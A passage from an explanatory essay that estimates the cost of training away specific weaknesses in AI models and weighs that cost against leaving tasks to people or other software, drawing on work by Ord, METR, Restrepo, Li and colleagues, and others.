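The computing then costs $2.4 million and the tasks cost between $200,000 and $2 million, for a total of $2.6 million to $4.4 million. That total excludes environments, and one faithful copy of an accounting package and five simple websites would add $400,000. It also excludes the developer's own engineers and any premium for exclusive use. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

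With 320 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each, the same occupation would cost only about $230,000 to $2.3 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the length and price of an attempt and the number of tasks an occupation needs.

The final step, checking for damage to other skills, could raise the cost. Training on new tasks can make a model lose older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a training method that avoids this by retraining the initial model in the last round. At Mechanize's prices, one more run over all 1,000 tasks would cost $480,000.

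None of these sums is large for a leading laboratory. By the break-even rule, if the developer earned $1 on each bookkeeping task after running costs, it would recover $4.4 million after 4.4 million tasks. Businesses need far more bookkeeping than that, but a rare occupation might never have that many tasks.

### How much a model learns from an attempt

All this assumes that 1,000 tasks and a few hundred attempts at each are enough. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which compares how much information a model receives in each kind of training.

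Ord estimates that pretraining gives a model at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits towards the end, when it can already guess most tokens. In RL with a pass-or-fail grade, the model may write a million tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the grade carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, and only about 0.14 bits when it succeeds 2 percent of the time.

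For the bookkeeping model, one run of 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks produces 32 billion tokens and costs $480,000. The 64,000 grades contain at most 64,000 bits of information, or 8 kilobytes. Pretraining on the same number of tokens, at 3 bits each, would provide about 12 gigabytes.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the information available in either kind of training. A grader can also award partial credit, which carries more than one bit. And some bits are more useful than others. A bookkeeper, for example, gains more from knowing whether the books balance than from knowing the exact wording of an internet comment. Ord guesses that RL makes models very good at the particular tasks they practise and does little for other tasks. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually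 made them worse at learning another. If language models behave the same way, developers will have to train away each weakness separately.

Later the same month, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimated how quickly scores rise with extra RL computing. In OpenAI's chart for its first reasoning model, o1, a hundredfold increase in RL computing raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33 to 66 percent. On this slope, going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times as much computing. A later chart for o3 shows roughly the same slope, with a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase. Letting the finished model think longer raised the score from 20 to 80 percent with only 100 times as much computing per answer, but the user pays for that extra computing on every question.

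A 10,000-fold increase in cost is affordable if the starting cost is low enough. It would raise the cost of a $100 training run to $1 million, but that of a $480,000 run to $4.8 billion. For a while, developers' spending on reinforcement learning (RL) started from a low base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much computing for RL as for pretraining. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive.

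The slope for competition mathematics may not apply to bookkeeping. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that results follow a predictable curve which levels off, at a ceiling that depends on the training method. A developer could therefore run the first part of the training, extend the curve, and stop early if the predicted ceiling is too low. But *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted scaling laws in Craftax, a survival game, and found that the best results for a given amount of computing didn't follow one straight line on a logarithmic scale throughout training. It argues against expecting scaling laws to hold in arbitrary RL environments. So a developer should probably measure the slope for each kind of work rather than use Ord's.

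### Why progress has not slowed

Goedecke notes in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that the length of task AI systems can complete has been growing faster, even though RL's inefficiency and ever longer training tasks would be expected to slow progress. He suggests that laboratories have learned to get much more from the same machines, often by correcting simple mistakes, which can help more than a new data centre. For example, the first training run of GPT-4 reportedly added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for the purpose.

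Some weaknesses also need little training to remove because the missing trait is easy to teach. Goedecke's example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Models failed on large versions mostly because, after working out that the solution needed hundreds of moves, they did not attempt it. They could write a program that solved the puzzle, or carry out any short stretch of the moves. He suspects that practice on long tasks taught later models to keep going, which would have helped with many tasks.

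Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to Ord. It accepts that longer thinking is often a cheaper way to improve than more RL, but points out that his slope is based on very little data and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The price of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly, so the extra running cost may not last. Developers can also make targeted training cheaper by starting from a better pretrained model. In the experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models that predicted text better before RL scored higher after the same amount of it.

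Redwood Research adds that steady progress has always depended on a series of advances, each of which looked large to the people who made it. On this view, better environments are another such advance, so they keep the trend going and shouldn't be expected to speed it up. Ord himself expected only a slight slowdown in 2026. He wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and that developers could afford another tenfold increase after that.

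His argument still applies to the cost of fixing a single weakness. Adding compute produced large gains while RL runs were small, but later gains have to come from greater efficiency or larger budgets. A weakness that needs 10,000 times more practice may be too expensive to remove, even while models improve quickly overall.

### Environments that models build themselves

Letting models write the environments and tasks could save the most money. Several research groups did this in 2026 for less than the price of one task written by an expert. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that produced 1,040 environments for office-style agents from written descriptions for $80, or about 8 cents each. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports producing 1,118 imitation apps for $302.12. *EnvScaler* (2026) puts the cost at about $1 per environment and 6 cents for each scenario in it. In *Tev* (2026), coding agents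 write a generator program once, and the program then produces each new environment in about 30 seconds of ordinary computing, without using a language model.

Generating training data works best when the correct answer is known in advance. To teach a model to read shipping forms, a program can invent the details of a shipment, print them on a messy form, and check whether the model recovers them, all without being able to read the form itself. Nobody can generate good advice for a grieving client this way.

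Quality is the main difficulty. About 17 percent of the GUI-GENESIS environments failed the system's own checks, and the researchers kept the last version of each anyway. *EnvAgent* (2026) tested a related skill, setting up scientific software so that it runs. Its agents succeeded with 36 to 49 of 54 projects, depending on the model, compared with 20 to 28 for simpler agents. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many quickly generated copies of websites were too buggy to be useful.

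*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test. Nine frontier models each wrote ten small interactive programs for the others to solve, each with a hint. The aim was a program that a capable model fails without the hint and solves with it, which shows that the program is hard but possible to solve. Each model revised its programs once after seeing how the others had played.

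The models wrote working environments, but most of these were easy. Without hints, the solvers succeeded in 84.9 percent of attempts before the revision and 78.5 percent after it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would drop a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time, because it has little left to learn from it. The best solvers weren't the best at writing environments. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a smaller model, wrote the hardest ones, and its developers credit automated environment building for much of its improvement after pretraining. Jin and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the environments. It improved most on other tests when it trained on environments written by the models whose hints had helped it most. A developer can therefore use the benefit from hints to choose good environments cheaply before paying for a full training run.

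In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that models were perhaps three years from building high-quality environments mostly on their own. The new results suggest that models have managed this sooner for small, self-contained environments. But each environment in the duels was a single program that allowed at most 24 actions, and building a faithful copy of an accounting package is a much larger job.

Even if the environments were free, developers would still have to pay for computing. In the example of 1,000 tasks, the total cost would fall from $2.6–4.4 million to $2.4 million. If each attempt also cost 10 cents to $1, the total would fall to between $32,000 and $320,000, and it would make sense to train away weaknesses that matter only to a small profession.

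### The cost of training for every job

A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to somebody who thought that writing training tasks for every human skill would be far too slow and expensive. He argued that a company that keeps finding missing skills and training for them might automate most jobs within about a decade, even if its models learned much less efficiently than people do. To decide between the two views, he wanted numbers on what it would cost to give every major job the kind of training that mathematics and coding now get.

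No published estimate covers the full cost of training a weakness away. The closest work is *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which ranks 894 American occupations by how feasible it would be to build RL environments for their tasks, but doesn't estimate what building them would cost. A language model rated the 17,951 tasks. It first excluded those that need a body, which removed 40.7 percent, then scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight questions, such as whether a grader could check the result and whether a computer could simulate the setting. On the final scale of 0 to 100, data entry scored 71, bookkeeping 62 and dishwashing zero. Musicians and chief executives scored low because their results are hard to grade.

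Redwood Research calculated what $1 billion would buy. One option was a million environments at $1,000 each, which is about 1,100 for each of the 894 occupations if spread evenly, not counting computing costs. The table extends the bookkeeping example to every occupation. The first row keeps the assumption of 1,000 tasks per occupation, and the second uses as many as DeepSeek used for coding.

| Tasks per occupation | Total tasks | Cost at $7.50 an attempt | Cost at $0.10 to $1 an attempt |
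|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 894,000 | $2.3 to $3.9 billion | $0.2 to $2.1 billion |
| 24,667 | 22 million | $57 to $97 billion | $5 to $51 billion |

These totals assume 320 attempts at every task, a price of $200 to $2,000 for each expert-written task, and no tasks shared between occupations. They are too high for manual jobs, which have few tasks that a model could practise on a computer, and too low for work that takes weeks, where a single attempt could use many millions of tokens. They also leave out the cost of environments.

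One large company could afford the first row. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on R&D computing in 2026, and a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Actual purchases may have been smaller. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. More recent figures cover training data of all kinds. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from model developers, and the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

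This money hasn't gone evenly to all jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public benchmarks to official lists of occupations and found that the benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks. Mercor sells data to fill such gaps, so it has an interest in finding them, and its count leaves out laboratories' private tests. Even so, developers have probably neglected many weaknesses in the uncovered tasks, because they have had little reason to measure them.

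The table also leaves out any benefit that training for one job might have for another. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which models excel at whatever people put into a training environment but are held back elsewhere. He thought this unlikely because RL already produces some improvement beyond the tasks that models practise. Any such transfer would lower the cost of training.

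## When is it cheaper to leave a task to people or to other software?

A few million dollars is a small sum for a large developer, but spending it makes sense only if the trained model does the work more cheaply than the people or programs that do it now. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery. Checking food quality takes about 6 percent of a baker's work, and a camera with a trained vision system could spot spoiled ingredients instead. But a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each would save only about $14,000 a year, much less than the system would cost to build and maintain.

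An AI system saves money only when it handles enough tasks for its average cost per task to fall below the cost of human labour. Svanberg and colleagues call the break-even point the minimum viable scale. They estimated that American firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23 percent, measured by wages, of the work that computer vision could do.

### Stopping short of full automation

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm either replaces people on a task or leaves the task alone. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) also allow a firm to automate part of a task and pay people to do the rest. Firms may prefer this because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

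Suppose, using invented figures, that each tenfold increase in spending halves a system's error rate, from 20 percent at $10,000 to 10 percent at $100,000 and 5 percent at $1 million. Each percentage point of error costs a firm $20,000 in staff time over the life of the system. Going from 20 to 10 percent costs another $90,000 and saves $200,000, so the firm should do it. Going from 10 to 5 percent costs another $900,000 and saves only $100,000, so the firm should stop at 10 percent and pay people to deal with the errors. If a hundred firms shared the system, going from 10 to 5 percent would save them $10 million in total and be well worth the cost.

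A language model that stopped at 10 percent would appear to have a lasting weakness, even though its developer knew how to fix it.

To measure how steeply the cost of accuracy rises, Li and colleagues further trained an existing vision model in 80 settings. They varied the number of categories the model had to distinguish (2 to 500), the number of example images per category (13 to 1,300), and the model's size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network (about 7,300 to 87.8 million). They used 4,000 observations to fit a formula for how error falls as data, training and model size increase.

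They then converted accuracy into labour saved:

share of labour saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req).

Each H measures uncertainty about the right answer. H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is what remains after the system has processed it, and H_req is what remains when a competent worker has finished. For example, a worker who sorts parts into eight equally common types needs three yes-or-no decisions to identify each part. If the system narrows the choice to two types, one decision remains. If the final answer has to be certain, the system has saved two-thirds of the labour.

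The formula assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. Psychologists have found roughly this relationship in simple choice experiments, but people don't always find it easy to continue a task that a machine has partly done. Li and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. Partial automation may therefore save less than the formula implies.

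In one fitted model, a small training run saves 80 percent of the labour on a task with two categories. Four times as much data and a hundred times as much computation raise that to 91 percent. On a task with 500 categories, the same increase raises the saving from 35 to 75 percent. A firm therefore has less reason to pay for the larger run on the simple task, where the small run already provides most of the saving.

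Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 vision tasks that Svanberg and colleagues had selected from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In 2023 Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people recruited online. They call these people domain experts, but relied on them to say which occupations they knew. They asked how often workers make mistakes on a task and how often someone would be wrong if they guessed blindfolded. Full automation in this study therefore means matching the usual human error rate, which may be well above zero.

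If each firm has to build its own system, 10.8 percent of vision work, measured by pay, is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. If all the firms in a narrowly defined industry share one system for each task, the figure rises to 96.7 percent. If the whole economy shares one, it reaches 99.6 percent, with full automation making up 95.8 points.

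Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome. Their numbers support this for firms that build their own systems, but when one supplier serves everyone, full automation is nearly always cheaper. Tasks with many categories are less likely to be fully automated. Even with a system shared across an industry, zoologists would keep more than half of their vision work, which includes telling apart about 260 kinds of animal. Airport security screeners, whose tasks have at most 15 categories, would hand over nearly all of theirs.

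The main obstacle for a single firm is the cost of engineers. Li and colleagues put it at $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it, or about $3.5 million over five years after discounting. To recover that, a firm would have to save about $770,000 a year, so more than fifty bakeries like the one above would have to share a system. The building and maintenance figures are uncertain because they come from a single IBM project, which made forecasts from past data and didn't involve images. If coding agents make this kind of engineering much cheaper, many more firms will find automation worthwhile.

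All these measurements concern computer vision. Li and colleagues argue that their conclusions extend to language models, which also show diminishing returns to data and computation, but they did not measure this. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* likewise argues that computer vision and language models are similar enough to have similar economic effects.

The comparison probably understates how much language models will automate. Li and colleagues assume that a firm trains a separate vision model for each kind of judgement, whereas one language model does thousands of jobs and its developer already sells it to everyone. Their result for a shared system is therefore the better guide for skills that many firms need, while their result for a single firm is more relevant to skills that depend on that firm's own records and habits. Brookings blames the cost of this customisation for the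 gap between the 80 percent of vision tasks that could technically be automated and the 23 percent that are worth automating.

### How many users make a fix pay

A developer deciding whether to train away a weakness faces the same problem of scale. Training a model on 1,000 tasks costs an estimated $2.6 million to $4.4 million, or $230,000 to $2.3 million if each attempt is cheap. Suppose everyone who needs the skill uses it 200 times a year, the fix stays useful for two years, and the developer earns $1 per use after running costs. Each user then brings in $400. The table shows how many users the developer needs to break even, and what the fix would cost per user for a 20-person laboratory and for 10 million office workers.

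| Cost of the fix | Users needed at $400 each | Cost per user, 20 people | Cost per user, 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $230,000 | 575 | $11,500 | 2.3 cents |
| $2.3 million | 5,750 | $115,000 | 23 cents |
| $2.6 million | 6,500 | $130,000 | 26 cents |
| $4.4 million | 11,000 | $220,000 | 44 cents |

A skill that every office needs, such as checking expense claims, pays for itself even at the highest cost if one office worker in 900 uses it. A skill that only one laboratory needs, such as reading the output of an instrument the laboratory built, would bring the developer $8,000, so no developer would pay for that fix, however easy the training was.

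The laboratory might pay for the training instead, because it keeps the whole saving. If each use saves ten minutes of a scientist's time at $50 an hour, 8,000 uses save about $67,000, which is still less than the $230,000 cost. But if models write the practice environments, the laboratory pays only for computing, and it saves money if each of the 320,000 attempts costs less than about 21 cents.

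It should also try cheaper methods first. A scientist could write instructions and worked examples for the model to read before each use. Writing them would take two days and cost about $800 in wages.

Whether a fix is worth its cost also depends on how the developer charges. If users pay a flat monthly fee, the developer earns nothing extra when they use a new skill, so the fix brings in money only by attracting subscribers or keeping those who would have left. At $20 a month, recovering $4.4 million takes about 9,200 such subscribers for two years, ignoring running costs. A developer may therefore leave a weakness unfixed if it irritates many people but few of them would cancel over it.

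### When work produces its own training data

The calculation so far assumes that somebody must buy the training data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data come free as a by-product of work, as when driverless cars record their journeys. People also produce data as they work, so over time they help train the machines that could replace them. Whether machines eventually take over nearly every task depends on two quantities.

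The first is the substitutability of tasks, σ. If the product of one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people buy about σ percent more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have a σ near zero, because nobody wants extra left shoes however cheap they are. Two similar brands of bottled water have a high σ.

A machine's productivity on a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data and η, the returns to data, lies between 0 and 1. If η is 0.2, doubling the data raises productivity by about 15 percent.

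For tasks that machines do, output is proportional to productivity raised to the power σ. Since output produces data, a task with data D gains new data at a rate proportional to D^(ση). Suppose η is 0.2 and one task has twice as much data as another that is otherwise the same. If σ is 2, the first task gains data about 1.3 times as fast as the second, which is less than twice as fast, so its relative lead shrinks. If σ is 6, it gains data about 2.3 times as fast, so its relative lead grows.

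The threshold is σ = 1/η, which is 5 in this example. If σ is at or below the threshold, the gaps between tasks stop widening and machines eventually take over nearly everything. If σ is above it, automation can stay partial forever, provided that tasks differ enough in how well they turn data into productivity. For example, suppose most readers would accept a machine's summary in place of a commissioned essay. As summaries get cheaper, readers switch to them and more computing power goes to producing them. People write fewer essays, so data about essay writing accumulate slowly, and hiring a writer remains cheaper than using scarce computers for the few essays that readers still want.

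Even when full automation is certain, people keep some tasks for a long time. Farboodi and colleagues show that the share of tasks done by people eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. The share then halves each time t grows about sixteenfold if η is 0.2, or each time t doubles if η is 0.5. People keep the remaining tasks because machines, though able to do them, are still inefficient at them, and computing is more valuable elsewhere.

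This long tail depends on the assumption that the economy's stock of machines is fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let the stock grow, their model produces explosive growth within a finite time. Developers are adding computing capacity very quickly, so the slow decline is probably a poor guide to the next few years. Farboodi and colleagues also chose the value of 0.2 for η for their simulations.

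Data from one task can also help machines with another, a form of transfer that Farboodi and colleagues call a spillover. If data from every task can reach every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks, machines eventually take over nearly all tasks, whatever the values of σ and η. In the essay example, practice at summaries would make the machine better at reports, and practice at reports would make it better at essays, so it would keep improving at essays even if people stopped writing them.

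Automation may take a long time to spread from one task to another. Farboodi and colleagues describe a core of closely related tasks that machines take over quickly, surrounded by tasks for which the core provides little useful data. Software and mathematics may be such a core today. Handling an unusual kind of insurance claim might remain a weakness for years because little of what models learn from coding applies to it.

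Farboodi and colleagues describe today's reliance on data written by paid experts as a cold start, after which ordinary use would supply the data. If nobody trusts a model with insurance claims, it may never get enough use to supply that data unless somebody pays for the first batch of training.

### Work that growth does not depend on

A task may also stay with people because computers have more valuable work to do. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and asks which work people would still do. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy and advancing science, while supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging court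 cases.

Restrepo shows that computers eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, meaning work that economic growth depends on. If only people did this work, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until it was worth automating. The same pressure doesn't apply to supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on. If replacing an hour of a potter's work takes computing worth $60 in other uses, and the potter charges $40, it is cheaper to leave the pots to the potter, even though a machine could make them.

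A task can remain cheaper to leave to people even as computers become more plentiful. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of computing falls as the supply grows, but it settles above zero because another unit can always produce more of something useful. If the computing needed to do an hour of a potter's work still costs more at that level than the potter charges, the work stays with the potter permanently.

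However, a task doesn't necessarily stay with people just because the economy can grow without it. Customer support is on Restrepo's list, but at $10 per million tokens, a support conversation of 10,000 tokens would cost 10 cents. A human agent couldn't match that price if the model handled the conversation well. His argument is stronger for work that takes a lot of computing to imitate or that would require robots.

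*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the analysis to physical work. If the supply of computing has a ceiling, people can keep a physical task simply because automating it is very expensive, so the weakness is uneconomic to fix. If the supply grows without limit, people keep an essential physical task only if no amount of computing can replace them, which makes the weakness unimprovable.

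In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect the transition to be slow because many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more to do with AI than with people. They write that people would remain cheaper for some vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by 50 percent a year, but in an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Thompson gave the figure as 20 percent. The bakery's system costs about fifty times what it would save, and that gap would close in about six years at 50 percent a year but in about eighteen at 20 percent. The gap would take longer to close for smaller businesses, and engineers' wages may not fall at either rate.

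Thompson and colleagues also report that improvements in how much computing a dollar buys on ordinary microprocessors slowed from 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. But for language models, more efficient algorithms had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in computing, or roughly a tripling every year. If that rate continued and applied to a given task, even a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in little more than four years. Anyone who forecasts that running costs will keep a task with people or other software for decades therefore needs a reason why algorithms won't improve at it.

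People may also keep a role as checkers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues against Restrepo that the bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what AI produces. Checking has to be paid for each time the model does the task, which reduces the value of fixing a weakness. If an accountant takes six minutes to reconcile an account and four to check a model's version, the model saves only two minutes. Making the model slightly more accurate saves no more time unless she can then check less.

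Thompson and colleagues add that some customers want a human to do the work. People watch athletes partly because athletes are human, so a faster machine would not replace them. This preference for humans is not evidence of a weakness in the machine.

### When other software already does the job

An ordinary program is often the cheapest alternative to improving a language model. Free chess engines play better than any person and run on a phone. If a language model plays chess badly, its developer could spend millions of dollars on chess training, or let the model send the position to an engine and read back the move. Similarly, the model can use a calculator for arithmetic.

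Under the break-even rule, a fix is then worth only what it adds beyond calling the program. Suppose a chess engine finds a good move for a hundredth of a cent. A model that learned to play equally well would save its users at most that much per move, and its extra computation would probably cost more. If so, the fix would lose money however many people used it. The model could therefore remain poor at chess indefinitely, while anyone who used it with an engine got excellent moves.

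A model can still make mistakes when using a chess engine. If it recognises the need for the engine 98 percent of the time and copies the position correctly 97 percent of the time, it gets the right answer through the engine about 95 percent of the time. But a model that learns to call programs can use thousands of them, so developers can spread the cost of that training over far more uses than the cost of teaching chess.

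*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight small tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Each model received instructions and an image, and had to answer within 2,048 tokens. On average, the models solved every addition problem but only 25 percent of the small sudokus, and they counted the zeros in a grid correctly 27 percent of the time. Once the numbers have been read from the image, a short program could take over and solve the sudokus and count the zeros exactly. But the models may also have failed because they misread the image or ran out of tokens, so these scores don't show how much a program would have helped.

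In another task, the models saw nine special characters, such as slashes and brackets, and had to type the same string. They succeeded 37 percent of the time. A text-processing program would be little help, because the hard part is reading the characters and copying them exactly. To fix this, a developer would need a better vision system, either inside the model or as a separate tool.

Switching to another language model can also be cheaper than improving one. The best single models in these tests averaged 82.5 percent, and choosing the best model for each task raised the average to 93.1 percent with no further training. At current prices in these tests, accuracy is a bigger obstacle than running cost. The two models that scored 82.5 percent cost less than 25 cents for twenty attempts at a task, while Belotti and colleagues assumed that a person would earn 25 cents for each correct answer.

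Calling a program is less useful when a user needs an explanation as well as an answer. A chess engine can identify a bad move, but a beginner wants to know in words why it is bad. A model that is weak at chess may invent a reason. A model that can't estimate the size of a sum may also miss an extra zero it typed into the calculator. A developer may therefore want to teach the model enough to explain and check results, and leave the exact calculation to the program.

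A program can also be expensive enough to make training worthwhile. Suppose an engineering simulator costs $5 per call, and a trained model could give equally useful answers for 60 cents of extra computation each. Each use would save $4.40, so training that cost $4.4 million would recover its cost after a million calls.

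## Does general progress remove weaknesses without targeted training?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) recalls a dinner where a biologist described a part of her work that she expected AI to struggle with. She has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was ordinary image classification, which a model could easily learn. Patel argues that the training would work but wouldn't be worth the effort. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to build one training pipeline for this laboratory's macrophages, another for its next small task, and so on.

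Suppose the biologist judges 20,000 dots a year, at five seconds each, and earns $50 an hour. Each judgement costs about seven cents, or about $1,400 a year in total. A pipeline that costs $4,000 to build would have to judge 57,600 dots to pay for itself, which would take nearly three years. The laboratory loses money if it changes its stain or its microscope before then.

A general model that could recognise the cells after a short explanation would make the pipeline unnecessary, and could do the work of thousands of others that nobody will ever build. Even expecting such a model can discourage a fix. If the laboratory thinks one will arrive in six months, a pipeline bought today will judge only 10,000 dots before then, work worth about $700. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier essay by Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks most companies are right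 not to invest heavily in training AI for their own tasks while models improve this fast. He expects such investment to become worthwhile before long, whether or not progress stalls.

### Skills that need practice

Patel argues that general progress won't be enough, and his evidence is that AI laboratories pay for RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If the laboratories expected models to pick up such skills on the job, he argues, they wouldn't need to teach them in advance. He accepts that it makes sense to teach every copy of a model to use a browser, since so many users need it, but he thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company.

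The purchases are weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Teaching a model a skill that millions of office workers need earns back its cost within months, so a laboratory would buy the training environment even if it expected general progress to produce the same skill two years later.

Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, describes the same work from a practitioner's side. To make a model good at an unusual programming language or a niche in healthcare, researchers find or generate a lot of data for it, remove poor and duplicate text, and paraphrase the rest. People, by contrast, learn a wider range of tasks from far less text and practice. Ng still expects these piecemeal improvements, helped by models' limited ability to generalise, to keep progress rapid. His account supports Patel's view of how weaknesses disappear and gives no reason to expect common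 ones to last.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that models become good at what they practise. He cites Mechanize's description of its own work, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to correct one failure seen in a leading model. For most work, he argues, the material for practice doesn't exist. The internet holds a great deal of code, which is the work itself, but only descriptions and advice about raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. A model that learned ten times as much from each example would gain little at such tasks, because there are hardly any examples of them.

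Reed admits that RL may generalise better than this account implies, but says that if it did, he would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by now.

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) argues that a language model's competence is a set of separate points, each with a small neighbourhood around it, and that these points are the problems whose solutions appear in the training data. A person who can do one task, by contrast, can usually do a very similar one. If Ruthenis is right, training would add points without ever filling the space between them.

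Some evidence from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, fits this picture. METR rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty for people too, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 failed at tasks very similar to ones it could do.

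Ruthenis also wrote that if longer reasoning led to mathematics being solved, which he did not expect, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. By November 2026 models had solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The training data could not have contained the solutions to those problems, so the neighbourhoods must at least be much larger than he thought. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, he finds it plausible that the current approach will produce "somewhat-general researchers and engineers", but he still limits unbounded progress to tasks whose results are easy to check.

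### Work that is hard to simulate

Timothy Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, attributes the difference between mathematics and most other work to how well a computer can simulate the setting. Roboticists call the difference between a simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. The company Figure taught a robot to walk entirely in simulation, collecting years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without adjustment. Hammering a nail is harder to teach this way because a hammer, unlike the floor, slips and turns in the robot's hand. A robot trained with slightly wrong friction may learn a grip that fails outside the simulation.

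Programming resembles walking in this respect, because the rules of a programming language fix what a program will do. Mathematics does too, once a model writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Lee argues that most office work is closer to hammering, since it involves clients, colleagues and other people whose reactions nobody can simulate well. He therefore doesn't expect AI to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

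When simulation fails, a robotics company can pay people to demonstrate the task, or deploy a mediocre robot and let it learn from its mistakes. Both are slow and expensive. A developer that wants a model to handle insurance clients has much the same options, so the lack of a good simulation raises the one-off cost of a fix but does not prevent one.

Reed thinks some of the missing information can come only from the market. Whether customers will like a product depends on preferences they reveal only when they choose whether to buy it, so there is nothing for a better simulator to copy. He also doubts that a laboratory could tell whether its models were improving at such work. He notes that even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test.

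Much of a job can be simulated even when the whole job can't. Patel doubted that a model could soon prepare a small company's tax return, because it would have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Mowshowitz replies that the job consists mostly of short steps, such as finding a receipt or filling in a field, and a trainer can check each one immediately. A model could practise these steps and ask the taxpayer about the rest, as an accountant does. This works less well for a negotiation, where a trainer can't judge a sentence until the other side has answered.

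### Behind, or improving slowly?

Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that sceptics confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. If a model is far behind but improving fast, its weakness is temporary. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on tasks whose results are hard to check.

The best measurements for comparing the two come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR defines a model's time horizon, h, as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance of success is modelled as

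P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))),

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averaged about 0.6. A model then succeeds 65 percent of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon and 23 percent of the time on tasks four times as long.

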